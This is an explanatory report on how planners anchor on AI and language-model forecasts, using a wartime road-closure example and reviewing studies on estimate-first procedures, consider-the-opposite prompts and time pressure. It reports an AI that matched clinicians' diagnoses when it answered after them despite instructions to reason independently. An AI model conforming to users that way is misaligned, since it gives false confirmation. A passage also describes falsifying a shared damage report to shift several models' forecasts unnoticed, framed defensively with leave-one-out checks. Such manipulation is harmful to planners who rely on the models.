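Models can share an error because they learned from the same material. Spiro suggested overlapping training data, similar designs and similar training on human feedback as causes of the correlation, but did not test which matters most. If most published accounts of bridge repairs describe peacetime projects, several models could underestimate the same wartime repair. The models' confidence may not reveal a shared error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence, although the sample was very small.

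Even quite different models will agree if they read the same report. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes research in which giving AI forecasters different evidence prevented herding. It advises evaluators to report how much the evidence overlaps as well as how much the models differ.

Someone who falsifies a shared source can exploit this overlap. Suppose three models each give a damage report a weight of 0.8, and someone alters the report so that it implies a repair 30 hours shorter. All three forecasts fall by 24 hours, and so does their average. The gaps between the forecasts don't change, and neither do the widths of their ranges if those are based on past errors. Planners, who tend to follow models that agree, would see no reason for doubt. If only one model had used the report, the average would have fallen by 8 hours, and the sudden gap between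 that model and the others might have prompted someone to check.

Past outcomes can reveal several of these faults. The staff should save every forecast and its sources before the outcome is known. Besides counting hits, they can then check whether the errors mostly ran in one direction and how strongly the models' errors were correlated. Measuring that correlation takes a long record. With 20 closures, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so three models could be equivalent to between 1.1 and 2.1 independent ones.

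Testing a model on old closures can also mislead if the model learned their outcomes in training. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared 15 models on prediction-market questions. The large commercial models seemed to be 35.8 percent better than the small ones, but the gap shrank to 8.9 percent on questions settled after all the models' training had ended. A fair test therefore uses only closures that ended after the model's training data did.

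A record of honest reports cannot reveal the first false one, so the staff can rerun the forecasts with each source left out in turn. If removing one damage report changes all three models' forecasts from about 36 hours to about 60, the staff should verify that report before relying on the models' agreement.

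## Should staff make their own estimate before seeing the machine's?

The argument for having planners estimate first is that they can't anchor on a forecast they haven't seen. In some experiments, estimating first made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But people who have committed to an answer often adjust it too little when the advice is good. Staff can avoid much of the resulting error by combining the two estimates with a rule chosen in advance.

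### How the procedure works

For the damaged route, the staff could follow five steps.

1. Planners receive the damage report and any other evidence, but not the machine's forecast.
2. Each planner writes down a best estimate in hours before the group discusses the route.
3. An officer who is not estimating enters the figures in a log, after which nobody can change them.
4. The same officer releases the machine's forecast.
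5. The staff settles on a final estimate, and the officer logs it next to the first estimates and the forecast.

Planners write down their estimates separately because a figure a colleague says aloud can anchor them just as the machine's can. Staff can use the log to calculate each planner's weight of advice and, once the route reopens, to see whether the planners or the machine came closer.

In the last step, planners can revise their own figures, or the staff can apply a fixed rule, such as an average that gives the machine's forecast a weight of 0.8 whatever the planners think of it. Revision lets an officer use what she knows about this particular closure, while a rule prevents her from sticking too closely to her first figure or dropping it too readily. The experiments below all tested revision or something close to it.

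The machine should also make its forecast before it sees the planners' figures. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen tested two orders of work with 70 clinicians. Diagnoses were 85 percent accurate when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when it went second, and 75 percent when clinicians used traditional resources. In a trial of this size, the three-point gap between the two orders is weak evidence that either is better.

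The order had a larger effect on the AI. According to *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, researchers later examined 58 cases from the trial. The AI had been instructed to reason independently, but its output matched all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it answered second, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. So if someone types "we think about 60 hours" into a language model's prompt, an answer of 55 does little to confirm their estimate.

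### Experiments with the general public

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared six ways of estimating risk, five of which used a statistical model's prediction. In the study, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would fail to appear or be rearrested, and 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each participant judged 40 cases. One group worked alone, one saw the model's prediction from the start, and one answered first, then saw the prediction and answered again. The other three groups also saw the prediction from the start, but one had the answer form already set to it, one was given an explanation, and one was told the actual outcome after judging each case.

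The people who answered first made the best predictions in both settings, but there was little room for improvement. Perfect predictions would have scored 1, and answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.75. In the trial setting, participants averaged 0.768 and the model 0.803. Green and Chen also found that participants in every group judged their own accuracy and the model's poorly, and didn't rely on the model more when it was more accurate.

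In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied what happens when the advice is wrong. Their 199 participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Two designs showed its suggestion immediately. Three others were meant to make participants think first. One required them to answer before seeing the suggestion, another to wait 30 seconds for it, and the third to click a button to request it.

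When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the immediate displays and 48 percent with the other three designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 percent, still well below the 49 percent among people who answered the same questions without AI.

Across all the meals, the two kinds of design did about equally well, with 56 and 57 percent of ingredients correct. Judging from these averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72 percent to 67 percent, which offset most of the gain. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three slower designs, so it is unclear how much answering first contributed. Participants who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when its advice was wrong. A staff that surveys its planners may therefore get complaints about the procedure even if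 it works.

Answering first can also make people consult the machine more. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) gave 130 people two puzzles known for tempting wrong answers. People without help averaged 33 percent, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start averaged 49 percent. A third group could first answer alone, and their average rose from 38 percent to 67 percent once they had access to ChatGPT.

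The third group sent an average of 1.33 prompts each, compared with 0.63 in the group that had ChatGPT from the start. The 41 people in that second group sent only 26 prompts, so at least 15 of them never asked for help. Perhaps people in the third group learned from their own attempt that the puzzles were harder than they looked. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether people who answer first are better at rejecting bad advice. People can also check a puzzle's answer once someone explains it, while planners can't check a forecast of 36 hours until the route reopens.

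### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied specialists doing something close to their normal work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. The AI gave its confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle at 60 percent or more.

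The triangle makes it possible to separate anchoring from sensible use of the AI, because a finding with 61 percent confidence is hardly more likely to be present than one with 59 percent. In the advice-first group, radiologists reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. In the estimate-first group, the shares were 25 and 40 percent. Recording a diagnosis first cut the jump from 28 percentage points to 15.

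The cost was that radiologists hardly used the AI after committing themselves. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5 percent of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89 percent of findings and were right on 90 percent, while the AI was right on 94 percent. Since each finding is either present or absent, one side must be right whenever the two disagree, and these figures imply that it was the AI roughly two times out of three. (The standard of truth was the majority view of at least ten other radiologists.)

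The advice-first group was right on 91 percent of findings, which was not significantly different from the other group. Fogliato and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for right and wrong advice on findings where radiologists usually agree.

| | Advice first | Estimate first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96 percent | 94 percent |
| AI wrong | 62 percent | 66 percent |

If these differences are real, estimating first helps only when the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. Above that, good advice is common enough that losing two points on it outweighs gaining four on bad advice. With 19 participants, neither difference is measured precisely enough to base a policy on.

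The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent treatment. When the AI flagged one, the advice-first group reported it 67 percent of the time and the estimate-first group 65 percent. For other findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Radiologists may have examined the urgent findings more carefully regardless of the order, and planners might do the same for a route on which lives depend.

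Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Members of the estimate-first group found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A staff could counter this by requiring a second look whenever a planner's estimate and the machine's differ by more than, say, 20 hours.

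### Pathologists who estimated twice

The radiologists in that experiment gave yes-or-no answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked experts for numbers, which makes their study closer to the route problem. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells.

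The pathologists first estimated all 20 images without AI. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The second round was an advice-first task because the AI's figure was in view as they judged each image. In an estimate-first procedure, they would have written down their own figure just before seeing the AI's, then revised it.

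AI support reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the second estimate from the first estimate and the AI's figure:

second estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's figure

They interpret the 0.44 as moderate anchoring on the AI's estimate. The figure was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. On a related measure, experts with more years of experience moved less toward the AI's estimate, and those who felt more confident with its help moved more.

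Although the average error fell, some of the changes were harmful. One common genetic test requires a tumour share of at least 25 percent, so the researchers checked which side of that threshold each estimate fell on. In 38 of the 560 second estimates, a pathologist who had been on the correct side moved to the wrong one, in line with the AI. In another 29, a pathologist moved from the wrong side to the correct one, also in line with the AI. Planners' estimates could likewise improve on average while more of them ended up on the wrong side of the 45-hour threshold for the detour.

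Rosbach and colleagues also sorted the estimates by the quality of the advice. The coefficient for the AI's figure was 0.74 when that figure was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. At first sight, the pathologists seem to have been fairly good at telling sound advice from poor, though unable to ignore the poor advice completely.

Sorting the cases this way could produce much of this difference. Suppose a closure lasts 40 hours, an officer first estimates 60, and the machine forecasts 36. The machine is closer, so the case counts as good advice. Two weeks later she studies the route again, still without having seen the forecast, and estimates 45. Her estimate has moved 15 of the 24 hours toward the machine's, which gives the forecast an apparent weight of 0.63 even though it had no influence on her. If her first estimate had been 42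 and the machine's 60, the case would count as poor advice, and the same second estimate of 45 would give an apparent weight of 0.17.

The effect can be large. Even if the pathologists had ignored the AI entirely, the coefficient on the AI would be about 0.82 for good advice and 0.18 for poor advice, because the number closer to the truth better predicts any new estimate. These values assume that the pathologists' two estimates and the AI's figure had independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, and that the true percentages varied much more than those errors.

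Experts probably repeat some of their mistakes when they see the same image again, which weakens the effect. If half of each error recurred, the coefficients without any influence from the AI would be 0.41 and 0.09. The observed coefficients, 0.74 and 0.30, are both higher, so on that assumption the AI's estimates drew the experts' estimates toward its own. But the sorting alone would account for 0.32 of the observed 0.44 gap between the two coefficients. The overall coefficient of 0.44 has the same weakness, as do the counts of estimates that crossed the 25 percent line. A group that estimated twice without any AI would have shown how much the second estimates changed without its influence.

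### Holding on to the first figure

Research on advice, most of which has people make their own estimate first, suggests that people usually give too little weight to other people's estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Soll and Larrick in which people moved about 30 percent of the way toward the advice, while 50 percent would generally be rational if the advice is independent and well meant. Reported weights for algorithms are often higher. Rosbach and colleagues cite averages of about 45 percent in one set of experiments and 54 percent among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. Gaertig and Simmons's football study was an exception.

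The 50 percent standard is right only if the adviser is as accurate as the person receiving the advice. If the officer's errors are 20 hours and the machine's are 10, the best weight for the machine's estimate is 0.8, so even the general practitioners' 0.54 would be too low.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may be slow to revise because they dislike abandoning work they have done or contradicting themselves, and because they look for evidence that supports what they already think. They add that people tend to regret a bad outcome more if they reversed a decision beforehand. The officer's own 60 may also act as an anchor, in which case the procedure has only replaced the machine's anchor with hers. Rank could make this worse in a staff, since a colonel may not want to be seen giving up his figure, so the log could identify estimates by a code instead of a name until the route reopens.

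It is less clear how much of the underweighting comes from estimating first. Calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, so everyone in these studies made one. Green and Chen got around this by using the average prediction of people who worked alone in place of the missing first estimate. The staff could do the same by having half its planners estimate without the forecast, then comparing the other half's estimates with that average.

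### What a low weight costs

Suppose that when the officer makes her own estimate first, she gives the machine's forecast a weight of 0.3, and that when she sees the forecast from the start, her final estimate is what a weight of 0.8 would produce. This is an extreme case, since the experiments found much smaller differences between the two procedures. The table shows her typical error (the square root of her average squared error), calculated using the earlier variance formula with the square of any bias added to the machine's variance.

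| Weight on the machine | Machine unbiased | Machine biased by 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 hours | 20.0 hours |
| 0.3 | 14.3 hours | 16.0 hours |
| 0.5 | 11.2 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 0.8 | 8.9 hours | 21.2 hours |
| 1 | 10.0 hours | 26.0 hours |

When the machine is unbiased, her estimate is more than 5 hours less accurate with the low weight than with a weight of 0.8. When the machine is biased by 24 hours, the low weight makes her estimate more accurate by about the same amount, and a weight of 0.8 makes it slightly less accurate than if she had never seen the forecast. The two weights do equally well when the bias is about 15 hours.

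Staff rarely know the machine's bias in advance. Suppose the machine is unbiased for most closures but 24 hours too low for some, and nobody can tell which. The low weight then gives the smaller average squared error only if the machine is biased for more than about 39 percent of closures. Errors that frequent should show up quickly in the log, and if they always run in the same direction, staff can correct for them and go back to a high weight.

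The low weight on the machine's forecast protects the officer only if her own estimate doesn't share the forecast's bias. If she has read the same falsified damage report that the machine used, and it shifts both estimates by 24 hours, her typical error is 27.9 hours with a weight of 0.3 and 25.6 hours with a weight of 0.8. Estimating first is most useful when planners have evidence the machine lacks, such as a call to the engineers at the bridge.

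### Combining the figures by rule

A fixed rule for combining the estimates lets staff withhold the machine's forecast from the officer without underweighting it later. She makes her estimate without an anchor, and the staff then give the forecast the weight that the record supports. If the record is too short to estimate the best weight, they can start with a simple average. In the table above, a weight of 0.5 leaves her 2.3 hours worse off than the ideal when the machine is unbiased, but less than an hour worse off than a weight of 0.3 when the machine is biased by 24 hours.

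With several planners, the staff can average their figures before combining them with the machine's. Suppose four planners each have errors of 20 hours, with a correlation of 0.6 because they have read much the same evidence. Their average has an error of 16.7 hours. Compared with using one planner, the best weight on the machine falls from 0.8 to 0.74 and the combined error falls from 8.9 hours to 8.6, a small improvement for three more people's time. If the four had unrelated errors, their average would be as accurate as the machine, the best weight would be 0.5 and the combined error would be 7.1 hours. Adding planners therefore helps much more when they use different sources than when they have all sat through the same briefing.

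A rule can also tempt people to exaggerate. If the officer wants a final figure of 55 hours and knows that the machine's forecast is 36 hours and has a weight of 0.8, she has to write down 131 hours. Withholding the forecast makes this harder, because she doesn't know how far to exaggerate. Using the median of the planners' figures instead of their average would limit the effect of any one planner who still exaggerated.

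The main argument against a rule is that it doesn't account for special knowledge. If a second landslide has blocked the route since the machine received its data, a weight of 0.8 on its forecast makes no sense. The staff could let an officer override the rule if she writes down a fact the machine didn't have. "It feels too low" should not be enough, since Green and Chen's participants were poor at judging when the model was wrong. Over time, the staff could use the log to check whether overrides improved the estimates.

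None of the experiments described here compared a fixed rule with free revision, so the case for a rule rests mainly on the arithmetic and on how little people revise their estimates. Commanders may also be unwilling to put their names to a figure produced by a formula.

### When to hold the forecast back

The staff gains most from holding the forecast back when its planners know things the machine doesn't, and when it has no long record showing that the machine is reliable on this kind of closure, as with a new model or an old one in a new war. Holding the forecast back for a while is also worthwhile with a good machine, because the staff needs to know how accurate its planners are by themselves to decide how much weight to give the forecast, and only estimates made without it can show that.

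Making their own estimate first can do harm when planners have little to go on. A newly arrived officer's estimates might typically be off by 40 hours. If she writes down a figure before seeing the forecast, and then gives the forecast a weight of only 0.3, her typical error is still 28 hours, compared with 11 at a weight of 0.8. She should see the machine's forecast from the start, and the staff should get their independent estimate from someone who has seen the road.

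## Does asking people to consider the opposite reduce anchoring?

An officer who has already seen the machine's forecast can't forget it, but the staff can ask her to argue against it before she gives her own estimate. In several experiments, asking people to argue against an anchor weakened its effect but didn't remove it. The request seems to push estimates away from the anchor even when the anchor isn't misleading, so it can make a good estimate worse.

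### What the prompt asks for

Asking people to consider the opposite is meant to correct the one-sided recall behind the selective accessibility account of anchoring. A planner who has to say why 36 hours could be wrong should also remember facts that don't fit that figure. The table compares this prompt with two instructions that can look similar.

| Instruction | Possible wording for the route |
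|---|---|
| Consider-the-opposite prompt | "The model's estimate is 36 hours. Before you give yours, write down two reasons why 36 could be too short." |
| Warning | "The model's estimate may bias your judgment. Try not to let it influence you." |
| Second estimate | "Assume your first estimate is wrong. Which of your assumptions might be mistaken? Change it and estimate again." |

A planner answering the first instruction might write that the bridging equipment is two days' drive away and that nobody has inspected the far bank. The warning gives her nothing new to think about. The third instruction makes her question her own figure instead of the machine's.

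Mussweiler and colleagues point out that people who try to correct a bias by adjusting their answer need to know its direction and size. In their view, considering the opposite requires only knowing that a bias may exist. But in their main experiment they told people which way to argue, and the prompt in the table also specifies a direction. A staff that doesn't know whether 36 hours is too short or too long must either guess the direction or ask for reasons on both sides.

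The strategy comes from research on social judgment. In *Considering the opposite: A corrective strategy for social judgment*, Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people don't consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments, one on new evidence about social issues and the other on impressions of personality, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair and unbiased did. Neither experiment tested numerical anchors.

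### Mechanics and an old car

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the prompt on 60 German car experts, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel to their workplaces, asked whether a dent was worth repairing and mentioned that he thought the car should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts could inspect the car, and all of them said whether his figure was too high or too low. Half then estimated the car's value. Before estimating, the other half heard that a friend of his had disagreed with the figure and were asked for arguments against it.

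| | Average estimate after 2,800 marks | Average estimate after 5,000 marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Arguments against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The anchoring index, calculated here from averages instead of medians, fell from 0.47 to 0.16. With anchors of 24 and 72 hours for the route, the gap between the average estimates of two groups of planners would shrink from about 23 hours to 8.

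Each of the four groups had only 15 people, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The reported test statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 to 1,370 marks, so the prompt could have done almost nothing or removed the whole anchoring effect. Experts in the prompted groups also heard the friend's opinion along with the request for arguments, and that opinion alone may have changed some of their estimates.

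The prompt may also have made it easier to contradict a customer. Mussweiler and colleagues doubt this, because the prompt raised estimates after the low figure too, and few customers would mind hearing that their car is worth more than they thought. But permission to disagree could be useful in itself if a junior planner is reluctant to question a model that her commander trusts.

It is unclear whether the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had put the car's value at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. The arguments moved both groups' averages closer to 3,300, but they moved the high-anchor group's average further from 4,500.

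In a second experiment, 31 students estimated how likely it was that German chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next election and that opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. They first compared each likelihood with 20 or 80 percent, numbers they had read were chosen by a random process. Some then listed three arguments for each event, some listed three against it, and the rest listed none.

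Whichever anchor people had seen, their estimates were higher after arguments for the event than after arguments against it. The difference was 0.97 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 between the high and low anchors. When the arguments opposed the anchor, people given the high anchor made lower estimates than those given the low one. With about ten students in each group, that reversal could be due to chance. But the procedure gives people no way to know when they have corrected enough, so three good arguments could take a planner well past the estimate she would have made without an anchor.

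### A larger test with public employees

Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues provide firmer evidence in *Designing to Debias*. They recruited 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom through an online platform. Participants set a maximum number of working days for answering citizens' emails, after considering either 2 or 90 days. In another task, they rated a subordinate's performance after seeing a low or a high anchor. Half of the participants first listed two reasons why the anchor might be too high or too low, whichever the prompt specified.

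| Task | Prompt | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer | No | 3.7 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Days to answer | Yes | 5.2 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Rating out of 100 | No | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.6 |
| Rating out of 100 | Yes | 71.7 | 81.6 | 9.8 |

The prompt reduced the gap by 31 percent in the first task and 47 percent in the second, compared with 67 percent among the car experts. All four averages moved significantly in the intended direction. These smaller reductions are a better guide to what a staff could expect because they come from groups of about 300 people each.

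An exploratory analysis of employees and managers gave less consistent results. After the 90-day anchor, the prompt led only employees to lower their limits significantly. After the low anchor for performance ratings, only managers adjusted their answers. Nagtegaal and colleagues warn that these comparisons had little power to detect small effects. The scenarios were also invented and had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people made better decisions.

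### Warnings and training

Warnings have done no better in recent tests than in the older experiment described at the start. In three replications with 657 participants, Röseler and colleagues found no evidence that forewarning people changed the anchoring effect, whether the experimenters supplied the anchors or participants generated their own.

Training has had mixed results. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an educational programme for public employees that failed to overcome anchoring, and an online course that succeeded when it included practice in considering the opposite. Lee, Dunbar and colleagues (2016), in *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game*, studied a game for teaching people about anchoring. In other laboratory experiments, a single session with a computer game or an instructional video reduced several biases, including anchoring, and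 some training benefits have lasted up to three months.

Unlike the car experts, a trained planner has to remember the technique without being reminded. The best evidence that training can work under this condition concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge trained 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it measured their bias. Because of the course schedule, some did the case before the training and others after it. Those already trained were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

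The result is encouraging, but the case required a choice between courses of action rather than a numerical estimate, so it doesn't show that a planner trained in March will avoid anchoring on a 36-hour forecast in June. Putting the prompt on the estimate form is simpler and doesn't depend on her remembering the training.

### A second estimate from the same person

Herzog and Hertwig (2009) used a similar idea to improve people's estimates, in a method they called dialectical bootstrapping. Participants answered factual questions, considered why their answers might be wrong, and then answered again based on those reasons. The average of the two answers was more accurate than the first answer, and the gain was larger than when people estimated twice without this step.

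If an officer first says 60 hours, reconsiders and says 40, and the closure lasts 48, her average of 50 is closer than either. She can't count on her errors cancelling out like this, because both estimates come from the same knowledge. If each has an error of 20 hours and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has an error of

20 × √((1 + 0.8)/2) = 19.0 hours

If the errors in her two estimates have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a typical error of 17.9 hours. Averaging her first estimate with that of an equally accurate colleague, whose errors are unrelated to hers, reduces the error to 14.1 hours. Thinking again is therefore a poor substitute for asking someone else, though it needs only one person. It can also make the estimate worse if the new assumptions are far-fetched. For example, a second estimate with a typical error of 25 hours and the same correlation would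 make the average slightly less accurate than the first estimate alone.

The gain almost disappears when a good forecast is available. The staff might combine the officer's figure with a machine forecast whose error is 10 hours and independent of hers. With the best weights, cutting her error from 20 hours to 19 then reduces the combined error by about 6 minutes. A second estimate is more useful when the machine is unreliable or the staff has no forecast.

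### When arguing against a number backfires

People who struggle to think of objections to a number may conclude that it was right. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to think one knew the outcome beforehand, in which listing two reasons reduced the bias but listing ten did not. They asked their own participants for only two reasons, after people in informal trials found the third harder to produce.

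Difficulty in thinking of arguments against a number is sometimes a sign that the number is reasonable. The car experts gave an average of 2.67 arguments against the 5,000 marks but only 1.33 against the 2,800, which was much closer to what they thought the car was worth. A planner who knows the route well and can't say why 36 hours is too short may have reason to trust the forecast, so the form should allow her to write "none". A newly arrived officer shouldn't draw the same conclusion, because she may not know enough to object.

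Prompts can also become routine. After 20 closures, planners may write "weather" and "enemy action" every time without thinking about either. None of these experiments repeated the prompt over weeks of real work, so nobody knows how quickly its effect fades. As a precaution, the prompt could be used only when a mistake would change the plan, for example when the forecast is close to the 45-hour threshold for the detour. It could also ask for a checkable fact, such as the location of the bridging equipment. Nagtegaal and colleagues add that writing reasons down may make people feel accountable, which could have a separate effect. They also cite research in which politicians made less informed decisions when they had to justify them, so the form should ask for objections to the forecast, not a defence of the planner's estimate.

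A more serious problem is that the forecast may be good. Collins argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that many anchors are sensible starting points. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate in 297 of the 531 cases that the researchers sorted by quality of advice. Routinely arguing against the AI could easily have made the pathologists' final estimates worse in those 297 cases.

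Mussweiler and colleagues accept that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if people correct for an influence that doesn't exist. A prompt that shifts every estimate by the same amount reduces the average squared error only if the estimates were previously off in the opposite direction by more than half that amount, on average. For example, a prompt that adds 8 hours to every estimate helps only if the estimates averaged more than 4 hours too short. If they averaged 2 hours too short, they would now average 6 hours too long.

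Whether it helps to reduce anchoring also depends on what people already know. Shu (2018), in *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, used anchors to improve hiring decisions. Participants saw predictions that gave equal weight to each piece of information about an applicant, and these made their judgments more accurate and consistent. Stronger anchoring went with higher accuracy among participants who hadn't found a better way to weigh the information, but with lower accuracy among those who had. Asking people to consider the opposite therefore suits an engineer who has inspected the bridge better than an officer who knows only the forecast.

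When the staff doesn't know whether the forecast is too high or too low, it can ask planners for one reason the closure could be shorter than 36 hours and one reason it could be longer. This avoids pushing every planner in the same direction, but it may reduce anchoring less, since Nagtegaal and colleagues cite evidence that specifying the direction works better than asking for reasons in general. Reasons on both sides could still make planners less certain. Mussweiler and colleagues cite an older study in which listing arguments against an answer reduced overconfidence in it. Being less certain would be useful to someone choosing how much reserve fuel to send, even if her best estimate stayed at 36 hours.

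### Counterarguments from an AI

An AI could supply the objections when planners have run out of ideas. The largest recent experiment on AI support and anchoring is *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation. Its 3,793 British and American participants estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day (about 9,900) after comparing the number with an anchor of either 100 or 50,000, which they had been told was random.

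One group had no AI. Another could click to consult a chatbot based on Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth group also had to use the chatbot, but instead of giving answers, it asked questions to make them reflect. The table shows the approximate medians that BIT's regression implies.

| AI support | Median after 100 | Median after 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 24,200 |
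| Optional advice | 600 | 10,200 |
| Required advice | 8,800 | 9,700 |
| Reflective questions | 300 | 19,900 |

When chatbot advice was required, the anchors had little effect and the estimates were close to the truth. In BIT's chart, the remaining gap is about 2,000 births, far below the gap without AI. But the chatbot could simply give people a good figure for a well-documented statistic. No chatbot has such a figure for a road that is still closed, so this result is weak evidence about whether counterarguments work.

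The reflective chatbot, which was closer to a consider-the-opposite prompt, did not significantly reduce anchoring. The estimated reduction was about 4,000 births (standard error 4,700), so a useful effect remains possible. The chatbot's instructions suggested general questions, such as what the person was assuming, whereas the prompts that worked in earlier experiments asked for reasons against a particular number.

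Many people also dropped out. In the group without AI, 94 percent finished the survey, compared with 70 percent of those who had to take advice and 65 percent of those who got reflective questions. BIT calculated that under the worst assumptions about who left, some of the anchoring results could shrink substantially or reverse.

Other experiments have tested AI-written arguments on questions without numerical answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants saw a language model's guess, either alone or with arguments. The arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that they helped when the guess was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a clearer gain from an assistant based on LLaMA-3.1, which gave participants either supporting explanations or counter-explanations, depending on how much they trusted it. Among people with very low or very high trust,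 the share of correct decisions rose from 58.4 to 67.8 percent. These figures combine both kinds of explanation, so they don't show how much the counter-explanations contributed.

None of these three studies tested whether an AI's arguments against a numerical forecast make people's estimates more accurate. A staff could run a small test on past closures by giving half its planners the forecast alone and the other half the same forecast with two AI-written objections. The test would need to measure how far each group's estimates are from the actual outcomes as well as from the forecast, because a fluent objection can move people's estimates whether or not it is true.

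The objections should also come from evidence that the forecasting model didn't use. Jhang's mixed results with several estimates from one model give little reason to assume that a model can correct its own anchoring by producing more text. If the forecast and the objections rely on the same falsified damage report, the AI may produce many objections about the weather but none about the reported damage.

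## Which measures still work when time is short?

The convoy could reach the turn-off for the detour ten minutes after the staff hears about the damage, so an estimate that takes twelve minutes would be useless even if it were free of anchoring. Deadlines also seem to make people rely more on a machine's answer when they see it from the start, although the evidence is mixed and some of the extra reliance may be sensible. Most of the timed experiments described here concern the order in which people see the advice and make their own judgment. For displays, competing estimates and prompts, a staff mostly has to work out the time needed from the steps involved.

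### Why a deadline might strengthen anchoring

If anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment, a deadline should make it worse, because adjusting takes time. Suppose an officer sees the machine's estimate of 36 hours and knows enough about the route to raise it to 60. Each fact takes her 10 seconds to recall and raises her estimate by 4 hours. She will reach 60 after a minute, but if she has only 20 seconds, she will get no further than 44.

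On this account, time pressure keeps an estimate closer to whichever number came first, so the prediction reverses if she wrote down 60 before seeing the forecast. She then starts from her own figure and moves toward the forecast, and a deadline leaves her closer to 60.

The other explanations of anchoring give less definite predictions. Under selective accessibility, facts that fit the anchor come to mind first, and a hurried officer might never get to the rest. Under extremeness aversion, there is no obvious reason why a large adjustment should feel larger to someone in a hurry.

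It can be reasonable to stop adjusting an estimate early. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a model by Lieder and colleagues in which people stop adjusting once further accuracy is no longer worth the time. It also cites Epley and Gilovich, who concluded from experiments that time pressure contributes to insufficient adjustment.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence on time pressure is. *Offloading Score* (2026) says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools, and uses the effect to test a new measure of reliance, which should give higher scores to people with one hour for a coding task than to people with four. Rosbach and colleagues consider the findings mixed. They cite one experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short, and a study of consumers' price judgments in which time pressure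 had no significant effect on anchoring.

### More time with the AI's answer in view

Rastogi and colleagues first asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass or fail a course. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 students with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in randomly ordered blocks, and could not move on early. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate. For eight students, they reversed a correct prediction to see whether people would resist the wrong answer.

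Participants disagreed with these eight wrong predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. A line fitted to all four time limits rises by about 1 percentage point per second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Fifteen extra seconds could therefore raise disagreement by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points. For the other students, disagreement stayed at about 10 percent at every time limit, so the extra time didn't just make people more likely to disagree with predictions in general.

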